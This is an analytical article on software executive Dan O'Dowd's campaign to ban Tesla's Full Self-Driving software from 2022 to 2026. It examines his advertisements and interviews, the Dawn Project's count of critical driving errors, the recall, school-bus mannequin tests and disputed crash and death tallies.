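# Dan O'Dowd's case against Tesla Full Self-Driving in interviews and op-eds, 2022 to 2026

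## Who Dan O'Dowd is and where he has made his case

Dan O'Dowd is an American software executive who has campaigned since January 2022 for a ban on Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software for city streets and highways. He founded Green Hills Software in 1982 and still runs it. The company sells operating systems and programming tools to makers of aircraft, weapons and cars, largely for the computers inside those machines. O'Dowd campaigns through the Dawn Project, a group he founded and funds to get unsafe software out of systems whose failure can injure or kill people.

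The Washington Post profiled O'Dowd in November 2022, and *Dan O'Dowd Takes on Tesla* (2022), in the coin collectors' newsletter The E-Sylum, reproduces much of the profile. O'Dowd owns what the Post called the world's most expensive coin collection. He grew up in suburban Michigan and learned to program on an IBM computer as a teenager. The year after he graduated from the California Institute of Technology, he designed his first debugger, a program that searches other programs for faults. Green Hills made its first big sale to the maker of the B-1B bomber. O'Dowd owns most of the company, which was worth just under $1 billion in 2019, when he sold a $150 million stake.

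Politico's *He wants to destroy Elon Musk* (April 2022) reports that on the Dawn Project's website he lists Boeing's 787, Lockheed Martin's F-35 and NASA's Orion capsule among the projects that use his operating systems. That month he told Vice, in *The Billionaire Running for US Senate to Ban Elon Musk’s Self-Driving Cars*, that Green Hills also sells software to "almost all car companies", though it makes neither cars nor self-driving software. Tesla's supporters say those customers give him a conflict of interest.

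He is also a long-standing Tesla customer. He told Vice that he owned three Teslas and had driven nothing else for 11 years. Two were Roadsters, the company's first model, and the third was a Model 3 with FSD, which he used to test and film the software. By early 2025 he said he had eight, and in 2026 he told Iain Thomson, in TechFinitive's *Meet Dan O’Dowd, Elon Musk’s least favourite billionaire*, that his family had nine, "just not using FSD".

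His account of how he came to the subject has changed a little. In 2022 he told Vice that his worry began about seven years earlier and concerned power grids, water plants and hospitals, all of which he thought ran on software that an enemy could break into. He heard about FSD only in late 2021, when someone pointed him to videos that Tesla owners had posted online. Three years after speaking to Vice, he gave Scott Douglas Jacobsen an account that centred more on Tesla, in *Dan O'Dowd on Lies, a Hitler Salute*. He said his doubts began in 2016, when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to Times Square, and O'Dowd waited for a demonstration that never came. Both accounts can be true, since the later one concerns the promise and the earlier one the software. But the early Dawn Project campaigned about hackable infrastructure in general,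 with Tesla as what he called the "poster child".

### Full Self-Driving, Autopilot and robotaxis

Tesla has sold two driver-assistance products that the public often confuses. Autopilot, the simpler one, keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. FSD also handles city driving, including intersections, turns, traffic lights and stop signs. Both require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla gave a "Beta" version of FSD to a small group of customers in October 2020, had more than 100,000 people in the programme by April 2022, and opened it that November to every North American owner who had paid for the option. The price of FSD rose from $10,000 to $12,000 in January 2022 and to $15,000 in September. Tesla has labelled the product "Supervised" since 2024 and has offered it only by subscription since February 2026.

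O'Dowd distinguished Autopilot from FSD. He told Vice that Autopilot is "entirely different" and "seems to be reasonably good" on freeways, and he did not object to it. Pacific Coast Business Times' *O’Dowd’s fight against Tesla, Musk continues* describes FSD as an extension of Autopilot, which is also fair, since FSD builds on the same functions. The distinction matters most when people count crashes, because a highway crash under Autopilot is poor evidence of how FSD handles a left turn in town.

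Waymo, Google's sister company, runs robotaxis that carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so the software has to handle its own mistakes. FSD relies on the customer to do that. Engineers class it as Level 2, the category for systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises and stays responsible.

The classification matters legally in California, where O'Dowd lives. Under the state's autonomous vehicle rules, a company needs a permit to test cars on public roads if they can drive without a human monitoring them. Tesla says the rules don't apply to FSD because it always needs a supervising driver. The lawyer Bryant Walker Smith argued in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021) that the rules necessarily cover unfinished automated systems that developers test on the road with a human at the wheel for safety. He had made the same complaint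 about Uber five years earlier. The disagreement is over whether to classify the software by what it can do now or by what the company is trying to build. The name "Full Self-Driving" does not help Tesla's case, because it suggests that the company is trying to build a car that drives itself.

Tesla was still defending its exemption in 2026, as California rewrote the rules. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), a technology blog, Tesla argued in its filings that its Level 2 cars should stay outside the rules entirely. It also opposed a Waymo proposal to stop Level 2 services from using words such as "self-driving" and "robotaxi", saying that existing advertising law was enough. Two months earlier, a California judge had applied that law against Tesla and found that the company had misled customers about what its cars could do, as Burnett (2025) reported in *Tesla under threat of California sales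 ban over Autopilot naming*.

O'Dowd said in 2022, and even in early 2025, that Tesla had no robotaxis. Those statements describe the situation at the time. By September 2026 Tesla had put its Cybercab, a purpose-built automated taxi, on the streets of Austin. Techdirt's *full self driving* coverage reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees US vehicle defects and recalls, was already investigating whether the vehicle complied with federal safety standards.

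### How he got the press to listen

O'Dowd took out a full-page advertisement in the New York Times on Sunday 16 January 2022. *NYT Ad Claims FSD Beta Would Kill Millions* (Mihalascu, 2022) covered it the next day. His central claim was that millions would die every day if FSD drove every car. He based this on a Dawn Project review of owners' videos, which found a serious error every eight minutes. He also offered $10,000 to anyone who could name another product from a Fortune 500 company that failed as often.

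On Tuesday 18 January, O'Dowd appeared on CNBC's *Squawk on the Street*. According to Tesla North's *CEO Who Targeted Tesla in NYT Ad Admits to Having 'Financial Interest'* (2022), a report from a site friendly to Tesla, he at first steered the conversation towards hackers and the power grid. He also spoke to Fox Business. By then Musk had replied on Twitter that Green Hills software was "a pile of trash", and Fox Business used the insult in the headline of its report, *Elon Musk 'trash'-talks software CEO's Full Self-Driving slam*.

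Three months later he ran for the US Senate as a Democrat. The Truth About Cars' *California Tech Mogul Launches Senate Run to Destroy Tesla* (2022) dates the launch to 19 April and describes its 60-second advertisement, a series of clips in which Teslas nearly hit pedestrians. Politico had reported the plan a few days earlier, without an on-the-record comment from him. People familiar with the plan said that running would get him the lowest available rate for television time before the election. They also said that networks would be more likely to air his accusations because a candidate's speech has stronger legal protection. According to them, he did not want to beat the sitting senator, Alex Padilla, and supported Padilla's re-election.

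O'Dowd's own explanation for his Senate run was less tactical. In The Hill's *California tech billionaire targets Elon Musk in launch of Senate campaign*, he said he wanted to show people "that this matters more than other things". He told Vice that the run was an experiment. If enough people voted for him, he could show other politicians how many votes his issue was worth. If asked about taxes in a debate, he said, he would answer that nobody will care about taxes after "cyber Armageddon". But he said he would use the seat if a majority gave it to him.

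His conduct fits the unnamed sources' account better than it fits a bid for office. Electrek's *Tesla attacked in multi-million-dollar national ad campaign*, citing his interview with Politico, reported that he had set aside $7 million and would spend $2 million on advertising across 36 states, though only Californians could vote for him. He also offered to step down if the legislature committed to banning FSD Beta from public roads. ITPro's *Tech CEO Dan O’Dowd calls out Elon Musk’s “false promises”* noted that he was one of 23 candidates and was not campaigning against any of the others.

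The campaign attracted coverage, and within about ten days of its launch O'Dowd had spoken to Politico, The Hill, Vice, Business Insider and the Bay Area television station KTVU, which ran *California Senate candidate's ad takes aim at Tesla's self-driving technology*. The title of the Politico interview began "Tech mogul on his quixotic Senate bid", according to InsideEVs' *Billionaire Rival Attacks Tesla In Pricey Ad Campaign*.

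In August 2022 O'Dowd released a video of a Tesla running down child-sized mannequins. Tesla's lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter, which Fortune (2022) and other outlets covered. In February 2023 he paid $600,000 for 30 seconds of Super Bowl airtime in selected regional markets, according to *The tech CEO behind the Super Bowl ad warning against self-driving tech* (Hetzner, 2023). Within days Tesla agreed to recall 362,758 cars with FSD through an over-the-air software update. O'Dowd claimed a partial victory, and his local business paper, the Pacific Coast Business Times, interviewed him again for *Tesla recall adds fuel to O’Dowd’s push* (2023). He ran another Super Bowl advertisement in 2024.

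### Interviews, profiles and articles he signed

O'Dowd explained his reasoning most fully in question-and-answer interviews, but, except at Vice, his claims were checked least there. Vice's interviewer asked about his financial interests and whether software that never fails is possible, to which he replied, "I do it every day. And I'm the only one." Vice's editors also put notes inside his answers. When he praised Waymo's record, they noted that his figure was true for 2020 but that Waymo's cars had more problems per mile the following year. Jacobsen, writing for International Policy Digest, mostly let him talk unchallenged. O'Dowd raised his count of deaths from 42 to 44 in the middle of an answer, after hearing from someone else in the room, and Jacobsen moved on to Tesla's marketing. Thomson's questions for TechFinitive were short and friendly.

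Reporters who wrote articles around his quotes did more to check or qualify his claims. He told Fox Business that the original Autopilot had used Green Hills software and that he had backed away from the project; the reporter could not confirm this and said so. The Washington Post wrote that his videos show what "appear to be" errors, and that his car was "allegedly" in FSD mode when it hit the mannequins. In Benzinga's *Tesla’s HW3-Equipped Cars ‘Legally Blind’ In California By DMV Definition* (2026), he said that older Teslas' vision is too poor for a driving licence, and the reporter printed California's eyesight standard beside the claim.

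The Santa Barbara Independent went further in that its reporter, Vince Grafton, rode in the car. He watched it turn left into oncoming traffic, stall during a U-turn and run over a mannequin beside a school bus. His account is first-hand evidence that the failures happened, but it offers little evidence of how often they happen, because O'Dowd's team chose the tests and staged the bus.

The Dawn Project's website calls O'Dowd the world's leading expert in software that never fails and can't be hacked. Politico was careful to write that he "claims" this, while Jacobsen and the Independent presented much the same description as fact.

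O'Dowd has also made his case in articles he wrote himself. In *Recall of self-driving Tesla cars doesn’t go far enough*, a 2023 guest commentary for CalMatters, he asked California to act where NHTSA had not. The editors later corrected a point about the role of a state traffic office.

He has also taken his case to hostile audiences. Four hosts from a Tesla owners' forum questioned him for Tesla Motors Club Podcast's *Interview with FSD Skeptic Dan O'Dowd*, and John Koetsier interviewed him for TechFirst's *Tesla full self driving*, an episode subtitled "worse than a drunk driver?" Jacobsen mentioned an interview that turned into a shouting match, which he blamed on the other side, without naming the programme or the opponent. O'Dowd replied only that debates with Tesla supporters "can get rather heated". When Jacobsen asked him in another conversation what happens to people who criticise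 Tesla's products, O'Dowd began with Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former fighter pilot whose students had evaluated FSD.

The table lists his main appearances in order, with the two undated podcasts at the end.

| Date | Outlet and interviewer | Format | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2022 | CNBC, as reported by Tesla North | Live television interview | New York Times advertisement |
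| January 2022 | Fox Business | Reported article with interview | New York Times advertisement |
| April 2022 | Politico, as reported by Electrek | Interview | Senate launch |
| 19 April 2022 | The Hill | News report with interview | Senate launch |
| April 2022 | Business Insider | News report with quotes | Senate launch |
| Late April 2022 | KTVU | Television news item | Campaign advertisement |
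| Late April 2022 | Vice (Motherboard) | Question and answer | Senate run |
| 13 November 2022 | Washington Post, reproduced in part by The E-Sylum | Reported profile | His campaign against FSD |
| 23 December 2022 | Pacific Coast Business Times | Reported article with interview | Wider release of FSD |
| 24 February 2023 | Pacific Coast Business Times | Reported article with interview | FSD recall |
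| March 2023 | CalMatters | Article he signed | FSD recall |
| Early 2025 | International Policy Digest, Jacobsen | Question and answer | Tesla's claims and Musk's politics |
| Mid-2025 | Santa Barbara Independent, Vince Grafton | Reporter's test ride | Dawn Project demonstration |
| About April 2026 | Benzinga | Reported article with interview | Tests of older Teslas |
| 2026 | TechFinitive, Iain Thomson | Question and answer | Spread of self-driving cars |
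| Undated | Tesla Motors Club Podcast, four hosts | Podcast interview | His criticism of FSD |
| Undated | TechFirst, John Koetsier | Podcast interview | His test drives |

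## The case he made in 2022: the worst software on sale

### The phrase and its variants

O'Dowd introduced the phrase "the worst software ever sold by a Fortune 500 company" in his New York Times advertisement of 16 January 2022. *Elon Musk responds to ‘tragic’ Tesla self-driving ad* (Cuthbertson, 2022) quoted the whole sentence, in which O'Dowd complained that families never agreed to be crash test dummies for cars running such software. The phrase does not appear in the study that the Dawn Project had finished on 3 January to support the advertisement, or in the group's tweet announcing the advertisement, which SFist (2022) reproduced.

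Taken literally, the phrase compares FSD with all the software that America's 500 largest companies have ever sold, including office programs and games. Nobody has ranked all that software, and "worst" could mean least reliable, most dangerous or poorest value. O'Dowd's $10,000 reward narrowed the meaning to how often a product fails, because a rival had to have "a critical malfunction every 8 minutes", as quoted by Drive Tesla Canada. But he took his definition of a critical error from a driving test, which doesn't apply to a word processor, so a challenger couldn't know what would count. Later in 2022 he raised the reward to $15,000, and autoevolution reported that the product now had to be in production, on the market for at least six months and never recalled. Those terms excluded old and withdrawn products, where most people would look for the worst software ever sold.

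O'Dowd worded the charge differently over the year. In January he told Fox Business that FSD was the "worst piece of commercial software that I have ever seen", which limits the comparison to software he knows and makes him the only judge. When he launched his Senate campaign in April, The Hill quoted him calling it "the most unreliable safety-critical computer system I have ever seen". Later that month he told Vice it was "the worst piece of safety-critical software I've ever seen". The claim about reliability is the easiest to test, because engineers can compare systems by their failures per hour. He told Vice that he wasn't exaggerating, because "We studied this." But the Dawn Project's study compared FSD only with human drivers and has no figures for any other software.

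The closest he came to such a comparison was with Windows 3.0, Microsoft's 1990 operating system, which someone had suggested to him as a candidate for worst software. O'Dowd said he had used it and that it might crash twice a day. Over an eight-hour working day that is one crash every four hours, about 28 times less often than the errors he counted in FSD. But he was recalling the Windows crashes from memory, and they were a different kind of failure, because Windows stopped working when it crashed, while FSD could run a stop sign and keep driving. His better point was that less was at stake with Windows, since a crash meant the user had to restart the computer.

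Mihalascu objected that the advertisement left out the word "Beta", so readers might think the software was finished. O'Dowd told Fox Business that FSD was really at the earlier alpha stage, when a company's own employees should be doing the testing. Tesla was charging for it, so the word "sold" in his phrase is hard to dispute.

### How the Dawn Project counted errors

The 8-minute figure comes from The Dawn Project's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Safety Analysis* (2022). The group found 54 YouTube videos by owners testing FSD Beta and graded 21 of them, a little over seven hours of driving. It used the scoring rules of the California driving test, which normally lasts about 20 minutes. A candidate may make up to 15 minor errors, such as braking roughly or forgetting to signal, but one critical driving error means failure. Critical errors include disobeying a sign or signal, hitting something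 avoidable, and forcing other road users to take evasive action.

The Dawn Project added its own category, the "likely collision", for moments when the car would "almost certainly" have hit a vehicle, person, pole, gate or sign if the driver had not stepped in. The results below combine the study's scores for individual videos by software version.

| FSD Beta version | Videos | Driving time | Critical driving errors | Likely collisions |
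|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 (December 2020) | 6 | 2 h 16 min | 33 | 9 |
| 10.0 (September 2021) | 2 | 40 min | 2 | 0 |
| 10.2 (October 2021) | 9 | 3 h 20 min | 29 | 8 |
| 10.3 and 10.3.1 (late October 2021) | 4 | 51 min | 3 | 0 |

O'Dowd's advertisement referred to "many hours" of video, but both of its headline rates come from the 4 hours 51 minutes of version 10. That footage contained 34 critical errors, or one every 8 minutes 34 seconds, and 8 likely collisions, or one every 36 minutes 25 seconds. The advertisement's rounded figures work out at 7.5 critical errors and about 1.7 likely collisions an hour if nobody intervened, compared with 7.0 and 1.65 before rounding. At that rate, FSD would make two or three critical errors in a driving test.

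The study compared FSD with human drivers in two ways. Insurers assume one accident every 17.9 years, and by that measure FSD was about 8,500 times worse. Federal figures for 2019 gave one crash every 483,000 miles, which the study converted to one every 16,100 hours by assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour. By that measure FSD was about 26,500 times worse. The assumed speed is sound, since national survey figures for 2022 give an average of almost exactly 30 miles an hour.

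The choice of videos could have inflated the count. Owners who film a test drive may seek out difficult streets, and they have more reason to post a drive that went wrong. Mihalascu accused O'Dowd of cherry-picking and thought he should have tested the software directly. The Dawn Project tried to reduce the bias by avoiding videos with strongly positive or negative titles and by drawing on as many channels as it could. It did not explain what other criteria it used to cut 54 videos to 21, and it graded only two of the 18 it had found of the newest version, 10.3.1. The grader was not a trained driving instructor and had to judge what would have happened without the driver.

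The videos could also understate how often the software makes mistakes. O'Dowd told Business Insider that the people posting them were "fanboys" who overlooked critical mistakes because they loved Tesla. Fans may not post their worst drives. A nervous driver who takes over early also prevents errors that the grader would otherwise have counted.

Other tests suggest that frequent failures were not limited to the Dawn Project's sample. In another article, Vice reviewed a half-hour video of version 8.2 in San Jose and listed about seven serious mistakes, including an attempt to drive down railway tracks. That is roughly one every four minutes, close to the Dawn Project's rate for version 8.0, though a video that a journalist chose to write about is not a random sample. A later test of version 12.5 by the testing company AMCI did not rely on owners' videos. InsideEVs reported that AMCI's drivers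 had to intervene more than 75 times in about 1,000 miles, or about once every 13 miles. An intervention is a looser measure than a critical error, so the rates are not directly comparable.

Eight likely collisions is also a small sample. If they were independent, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one every 18 minutes to one every 84 minutes. Even the lowest rate in that range is far higher than the human rate of one crash every 16,100 hours. Selective posting might inflate FSD's error rate several times over, but it is hard to see how it could inflate it thousands of times. The count is good evidence that FSD could not drive unsupervised in 2021, which Tesla conceded by requiring a driver, but it is much weaker evidence for the exact figure of eight minutes.

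### Would millions have died every day?

The study covers collisions but does not estimate deaths, so it does not by itself support the advertisement's claim about millions of deaths a day. Public U.S. statistics provide the figures needed to get from collisions to deaths.

1. Americans spent 93 billion hours driving in 2022, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), or about 255 million hours a day. Suppose that FSD drives for all of them and nobody ever intervenes.
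2. At 1.65 likely collisions an hour, that makes about 420 million collisions a day. This assumes that the rate in owners' videos applies everywhere, including on freeways, where driving is usually simpler.
3. NHTSA counted 42,721 deaths and 5,930,697 police-reported crashes in 2022, or one death for every 139 crashes. Suppose that FSD's collisions are just as deadly.
4. Dividing 420 million by 139 gives about 3 million deaths a day.

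On those assumptions, the claim holds for the United States alone. It also holds with newer data. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) put driving time in 2024 at 96 billion hours. Combining that figure with the deaths and crashes in NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives an answer of about 2.7 million.

The third step is the weakest. Most crashes that police record are minor. In NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, 4.4 million of 6.1 million involved only property damage. But the Dawn Project's likely collisions include contact with a gate or a sign, and many such bumps would never reach a police report. If FSD's collisions were a third as deadly as the average recorded crash, the daily death toll would be about one million. On the other hand, a human driver often brakes before hitting something, while a car that has not detected the obstacle will hit it at full speed.

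The calculation also assumes that cars keep driving after they crash, so "millions every day" expresses an error rate but could not literally happen. The average driver spends about an hour a day at the wheel and would average 1.65 collisions a day. At 3 million deaths a day, the country's whole population would be dead in under four months. If every car stopped for good after its first collision, about four in five drivers would crash on the first day and roughly 1.5 million people would die. The daily toll would then fall because fewer cars would be left on the road.

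It also did not describe what was happening on the roads, where drivers were supervising the software. In January 2022 Musk agreed with an investor's claim that FSD Beta had not caused one accident or injury, though Fox Business noted that NHTSA was looking into a crash in Brea, California. Three months later InsideEVs still reported no known deaths or injuries. Software that makes a critical error every eight minutes can have few crashes if its drivers catch nearly all of the errors, and the Dawn Project's count shows how often drivers had to catch one.

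The rate is for the 2021 software. By February 2026 Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026), or about once every 57,000 miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is one crash every 1,900 hours. With that rate, the same four steps give about 1,000 deaths a day, compared with an actual average of 117 in 2022. This comparison favours Tesla because its robotaxis drove only in a limited area, mostly with an employee on board.

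### Fixing software overnight

O'Dowd also objected to how Tesla made its software, an argument he made most fully in Vice. His example was a release of FSD Beta on 24 October 2021, a date that Vice's editors confirmed. Drivers soon reported that their cars were slamming on the brakes for no reason, and Tesla withdrew the release. By his account, engineers fixed the bug within hours, tried the new version in a few cars around Fremont, California, on a mild afternoon, and sent it to 10,000 customers the next morning. The videos in the Dawn Project's study fit that order, with cars running version 10.3 on 24 and 25 October and version 10.3.1 on the 26th.

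He said the press had praised Tesla for its speed and for "not requiring a recall". He was wrong about the recall. At the end of that month, Tesla filed one with NHTSA for nearly 12,000 cars over the false braking. FSD itself therefore did not meet the "never recalled" condition of his later $15,000 reward.

His reasoning doesn't depend on that detail. A change to one part of a program can break another part that used to work, and engineers can't find the new fault by testing only the one they just fixed. So for something like a car's brakes, he wanted Tesla to repeat its tests in all reasonable conditions, including those in Nome, Alaska, in the Saudi desert and on the 14,000-foot summit of Pikes Peak. He thought this should take at least weeks. The October release supports him on one point, because Tesla's own checks missed a fault that customers noticed almost at once. But he gave no example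 of an overnight fix that caused a new fault.

O'Dowd blamed Silicon Valley's habit of releasing products that mostly work, winning customers, and then fixing the faults they complain about, an approach summed up in Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things". He accepted that this makes sense for products that users can simply restart, but FSD's customers were finding the faults in traffic. He said he would not have minded 10 or even 50 professional test drivers, but Tesla had given the software to 100,000 people. Fox Business explained that Tesla at first admitted only owners whose cars had recorded a high enough driving safety score. This screening selects careful drivers but does not train them to supervise software that usually drives correctly.

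O'Dowd proposed regulating self-driving software like aircraft software. Regulators and manufacturers have long followed standards for developing and testing aircraft software, and he credited these with the rarity of airliner crashes. He argued that within five or ten years more people would be riding in self-driving cars than in aircraft at any given moment, so the rules for cars should be at least as strict. He did not name a standard, but the main one for civil aircraft is DO-178C. It requires more checking when a failure would have worse consequences, and it requires developers to trace their code back to written requirements. This approach suits a flight-control program better than FSD, which relies on neural networks trained on examples, because nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising a pedestrian. The thorough retesting he demanded could easily be applied to such software,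 but the rest of the aviation method would need adapting.

Tesla's supporters argued against any slower process on the grounds that, if self-driving cars will one day save a million lives a year, each day's delay means about 3,000 more deaths. O'Dowd repeated this argument to Vice himself and replied that FSD was not going to save those lives, though companies already running cars without drivers, such as Waymo, might. His reply depends on the software staying as bad as it was, but the Dawn Project's own study had found that FSD's rate of critical errors fell by 52% in about nine months.

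### Power grids, hospitals and the ban he wanted

O'Dowd tied FSD to his older worry that power grids, water plants and hospitals could be hacked. He told Vice that someone like Vladimir Putin could shut off the country's power by "pushing a button", and that an attacker could take over self-driving cars and use them as weapons. Electrek reported that in his Politico interview he promised to talk only about Tesla and how vulnerable power grids and water plants are to cyberattack.

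O'Dowd presented FSD's driving errors and the hacking of infrastructure as one problem because he blamed both on careless software in places where failure kills people. But a hacked power station fails because someone attacks it, while a car can turn into oncoming traffic because of a fault in its own software. The 8-minute count covers only driving errors and is no evidence that anyone could break into a Tesla, let alone a hospital. FSD did give him failures that television viewers could see, which a vulnerable water plant could not.

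His remedy for both was software that "never fails and can't be hacked". When Vice's interviewer doubted that anyone could make it, O'Dowd said he did so every day and cited the B-2, B-52, F-16, F-22 and F-35 aircraft. He said his systems had never been hacked, although the Russian and Chinese militaries wanted to get into them more than anything else. He also said Green Hills refuses to add a feature for a customer until it has worked out how to make that feature secure. Most of this is about hacking. He offered his word that the software never fails, and outsiders can't easily inspect a bomber's software to check. An operating system also has a narrower job than FSD. It shares out a computer's memory and processing time among programs, and it can do that perfectly while a driving program running on it misreads a junction.

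O'Dowd's demand was much narrower than his diagnosis. The January advertisement called for FSD to come off public roads until it had "1,000 times fewer critical malfunctions", as midian182 reported in *Elon Musk responds to 'tragic' ad slamming Tesla's Full Self-Driving software*. That would mean one critical malfunction about every 143 hours. At the rate of improvement the Dawn Project had measured, Tesla would have needed about seven years to reach that rate. The group forecast that FSD would take 7.8 to 8.8 years to match human drivers on collisions. By April O'Dowd was calling for an immediate ban, and Vice reported that he was circulating a petition to Congress.

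O'Dowd wanted no action against Autopilot or self-driving cars in general. That fits his evidence, since the Dawn Project had counted errors only in FSD, but it fits his engineering argument less well. Autopilot came from the same company, and if overnight fixes and customer testing are unacceptable in anything that controls a car's brakes, aviation-style rules would have to cover Autopilot too. He exempted it because of its performance on freeways, which is a judgement about results rather than about how Tesla wrote the software.

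## How his argument changed from 2023 to 2026

### The 2023 recall and his appeal to California

O'Dowd took the February 2023 recall as proof that he had been right, though he called the remedy, a software update, "woefully inadequate". In a statement that Hetzner quoted, he said Tesla had "finally acknowledged" the flaws his tests had found, and so "we have achieved our goal". But NHTSA noted that Tesla disputed the agency's findings and had agreed to the recall "out of an abundance of caution".

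The faults in the recall were also milder than those in O'Dowd's advertising. According to NHTSA, FSD might go straight from a turn-only lane, roll through a stop sign, enter a junction on a yellow light without due caution, or react too little to a change in the speed limit. The agency said the risk arose in "specific and rare circumstances". Hetzner thought this was very different from O'Dowd's claim that Teslas "indiscriminately mow down" small children.

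The next month, in his CalMatters article, O'Dowd argued that NHTSA was handling Tesla "with kid gloves" and had negotiated the recall only after his Super Bowl advertisement criticised the agency for doing nothing. The advertisement did run three days before NHTSA published the recall. But the agency had opened its investigation in August 2021, five months before his first advertisement, and three days is very little time to negotiate so large a recall.

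Because the federal government had let him down, O'Dowd wanted California to act. He said a state law that had taken effect that January, Senate Bill 1398, "essentially bans" Tesla from advertising its cars as Full Self-Driving. He overstated the law's effect, because Tesla kept the name and added "Supervised" only in 2024. He also cited a new shareholder lawsuit that accused Tesla and Musk of misleading statements about the technology. He contrasted companies that tested self-driving cars responsibly in San Francisco with Tesla, which had given unfinished software to hundreds of thousands of customers.

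O'Dowd asked the state to keep FSD off the road "unless and until it is proven safe". In an advertisement a year earlier, he had set the threshold at 1,000 times fewer critical malfunctions. The new demand put the burden of proof on Tesla, as regulators do with makers of new drugs and aircraft, but it did not specify what would count as proof.

### From error rates to school buses

By then O'Dowd had found a simpler way to make his case. The Los Angeles Times' *California billionaire ramps up attack on Elon Musk’s Tesla* (2023) describes his 2023 Super Bowl advertisement, which showed Teslas hitting child-sized mannequins, passing a stopped school bus and striking strollers in a car park. Viewers can judge the school bus failure for themselves, because every American driver learns to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing. To judge an error rate, they have to trust the person who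 chose the videos and decided what an error was.

O'Dowd still cited the 8-minute count in his 2025 interview with Jacobsen, but he spent much longer on how FSD handles stopped school buses. He said it mistakes the bus for a truck with its hazard lights on, so it checks the other lane and goes around, as a human driver would with such a truck. He thought FSD's failure to obey "Do Not Enter" signs was even less excusable, because the rule is so easy to program.

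His explanation of the school-bus failure is incomplete. In a 2025 test in Austin, a Model Y with FSD version 13.2.9 passed a stopped bus and ran over a child-sized dummy. Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* reports that the system identified the dummy as a pedestrian but did not slow down. Mistaking the bus for a truck might explain why the car passed it, but not why the car failed to brake for a pedestrian it had identified.

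The Dawn Project (2026) reports that it repeated the Austin test eight times. Each time, the car passed the bus and hit the mannequin without braking, disengaging or alerting the driver. If the runs were independent, a car that failed only half the time would have a 1 in 256 chance of failing all eight. So the failure was close to certain in that setting, and O'Dowd had been complaining about it for more than two years. The test can't measure how often FSD meets a stopped school bus while the Tesla's driver isn't paying attention, which determines how many children get hurt.

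### The crash in North Carolina

O'Dowd told Jacobsen that his warning had come true. Several months after the commercial, he said, a Tesla "operating on Full Self-Driving" hit a child who had just got off a school bus in North Carolina. He said the child spent three months in hospital, on a respirator, with a broken collarbone and leg.

The crash happened on 15 March 2023, about a month after the commercial. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that a Model Y hit a 17-year-old student who was crossing the road to his house, after its driver failed to stop for a bus displaying all its warning devices. A helicopter took the student to hospital with life-threatening injuries. Two days later the hospital listed him in good condition, which is hard to reconcile with a long period on a respirator. But he was seriously hurt. Jalopnik lists a fractured neck and a broken leg, and the Santa Barbara Independent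 also says he was in hospital for months.

O'Dowd's claim about the software has less support. ABC11 reported that NHTSA sent a special investigation team, as it does when it suspects that a driver-assistance system such as Autopilot or FSD was on. A year later, after NHTSA finished its Autopilot investigation, The Verge Today reported that the driver had been using Autopilot. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also lists the crash under Autopilot.

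If those reports are right, the crash is poor evidence that FSD can't recognise a school bus. It is better evidence of the danger of driver inattention, which O'Dowd had dismissed in 2022 when he told Vice that "autopilot's okay". NHTSA concluded that drivers using Autopilot or FSD "were not sufficiently engaged in the driving task" and that Tesla had not done enough to keep their attention on the road.

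### Rides for lawmakers and reporters

O'Dowd also told Jacobsen that his team had taken California's attorney general, members of Congress and state senators for rides to show them FSD's failures, and had gone to Sacramento to demonstrate the software to a dozen legislators. For the attorney general's ride, the team rented a school bus with a driver, parked it at the roadside and had the Tesla drive past. O'Dowd said he asked passengers before the ride whether they thought FSD drove better than a human, and that afterward they all said it did not.

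The Santa Barbara Independent's reporter had the same reaction to his ride, calling it "terrifying". He wrote that the car failed every test, including one at a road-closure sign, but he blamed the North Carolina crash on the driver because FSD requires constant attention. He also dated O'Dowd's commercial to 2024 and placed the crash a month after the commercial, a year later than it happened.

O'Dowd's team chose the tests, but his willingness to invite legislators and reporters to watch is still some evidence that the car failed them regularly. If the fault had been rare, he would have risked the car passing in front of his guests.

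The rides supported a broader lobbying campaign. The Dawn Project held the Austin demonstration in June 2025 with Tesla Takedown, a protest movement, and took part in a congressional briefing that November. The briefing featured Neima Benavides, who had won a lawsuit against Tesla over a fatal 2019 crash. The car was on Autopilot, and Tesla had not yet released FSD Beta.

Autobody News' *Group Calls for Tesla Full Self-Driving Software Ban After Failed Safety Tests* reported that O'Dowd was still calling for an immediate ban in 2025. By April 2026 the group was asking Congress, California and NHTSA for more specific measures: closing the "Level 2 loophole" that exempts FSD from most of the rules for automated vehicles, making companies register where and in what conditions their software can drive safely, and requiring crash reports in real time. These measures would make Tesla's safety much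 easier to check, but none would by itself take FSD off the road.

### Counting the dead

In 2022 O'Dowd had no deaths to cite. By 2025 he was giving a death toll in interviews and attributing all of it to FSD. In a May 2024 press release, The Dawn Project (2024) had already treated Autopilot and FSD as one product, referring to Tesla's "self-driving software, known as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving".

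In the release, the Dawn Project disputed Musk's claim that supervised FSD was about four times safer than a human driver. It said NHTSA had estimated that Tesla's safety reports left out 82% of police-reported crashes. If so, the true number of crashes would be about 5.6 times higher, making FSD about 1.4 times as dangerous as a human driver. The release described FSD as "far less safe", which overstates that difference. The calculation also assumes that Musk's figure for human drivers included the minor crashes that Tesla had left out of its own. The Dawn Project added that owners turned FSD off 85% of the time, which it said they wouldn't do if FSD made them safer, but they might also turn it off because supervising it is tiring.

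In 2023, Politico reported more than a dozen deaths. It may have relied on that year's Washington Post analysis of NHTSA data, which InsideEVs summarised. The later totals come from O'Dowd and his group.

| Date | Crashes | Deaths | Where the total appeared | How the source described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 736 | 17 fatal crashes | Washington Post analysis, in InsideEVs | Autopilot |
| Early 2025 | 1,700 | 44 | O'Dowd, to Jacobsen | FSD |
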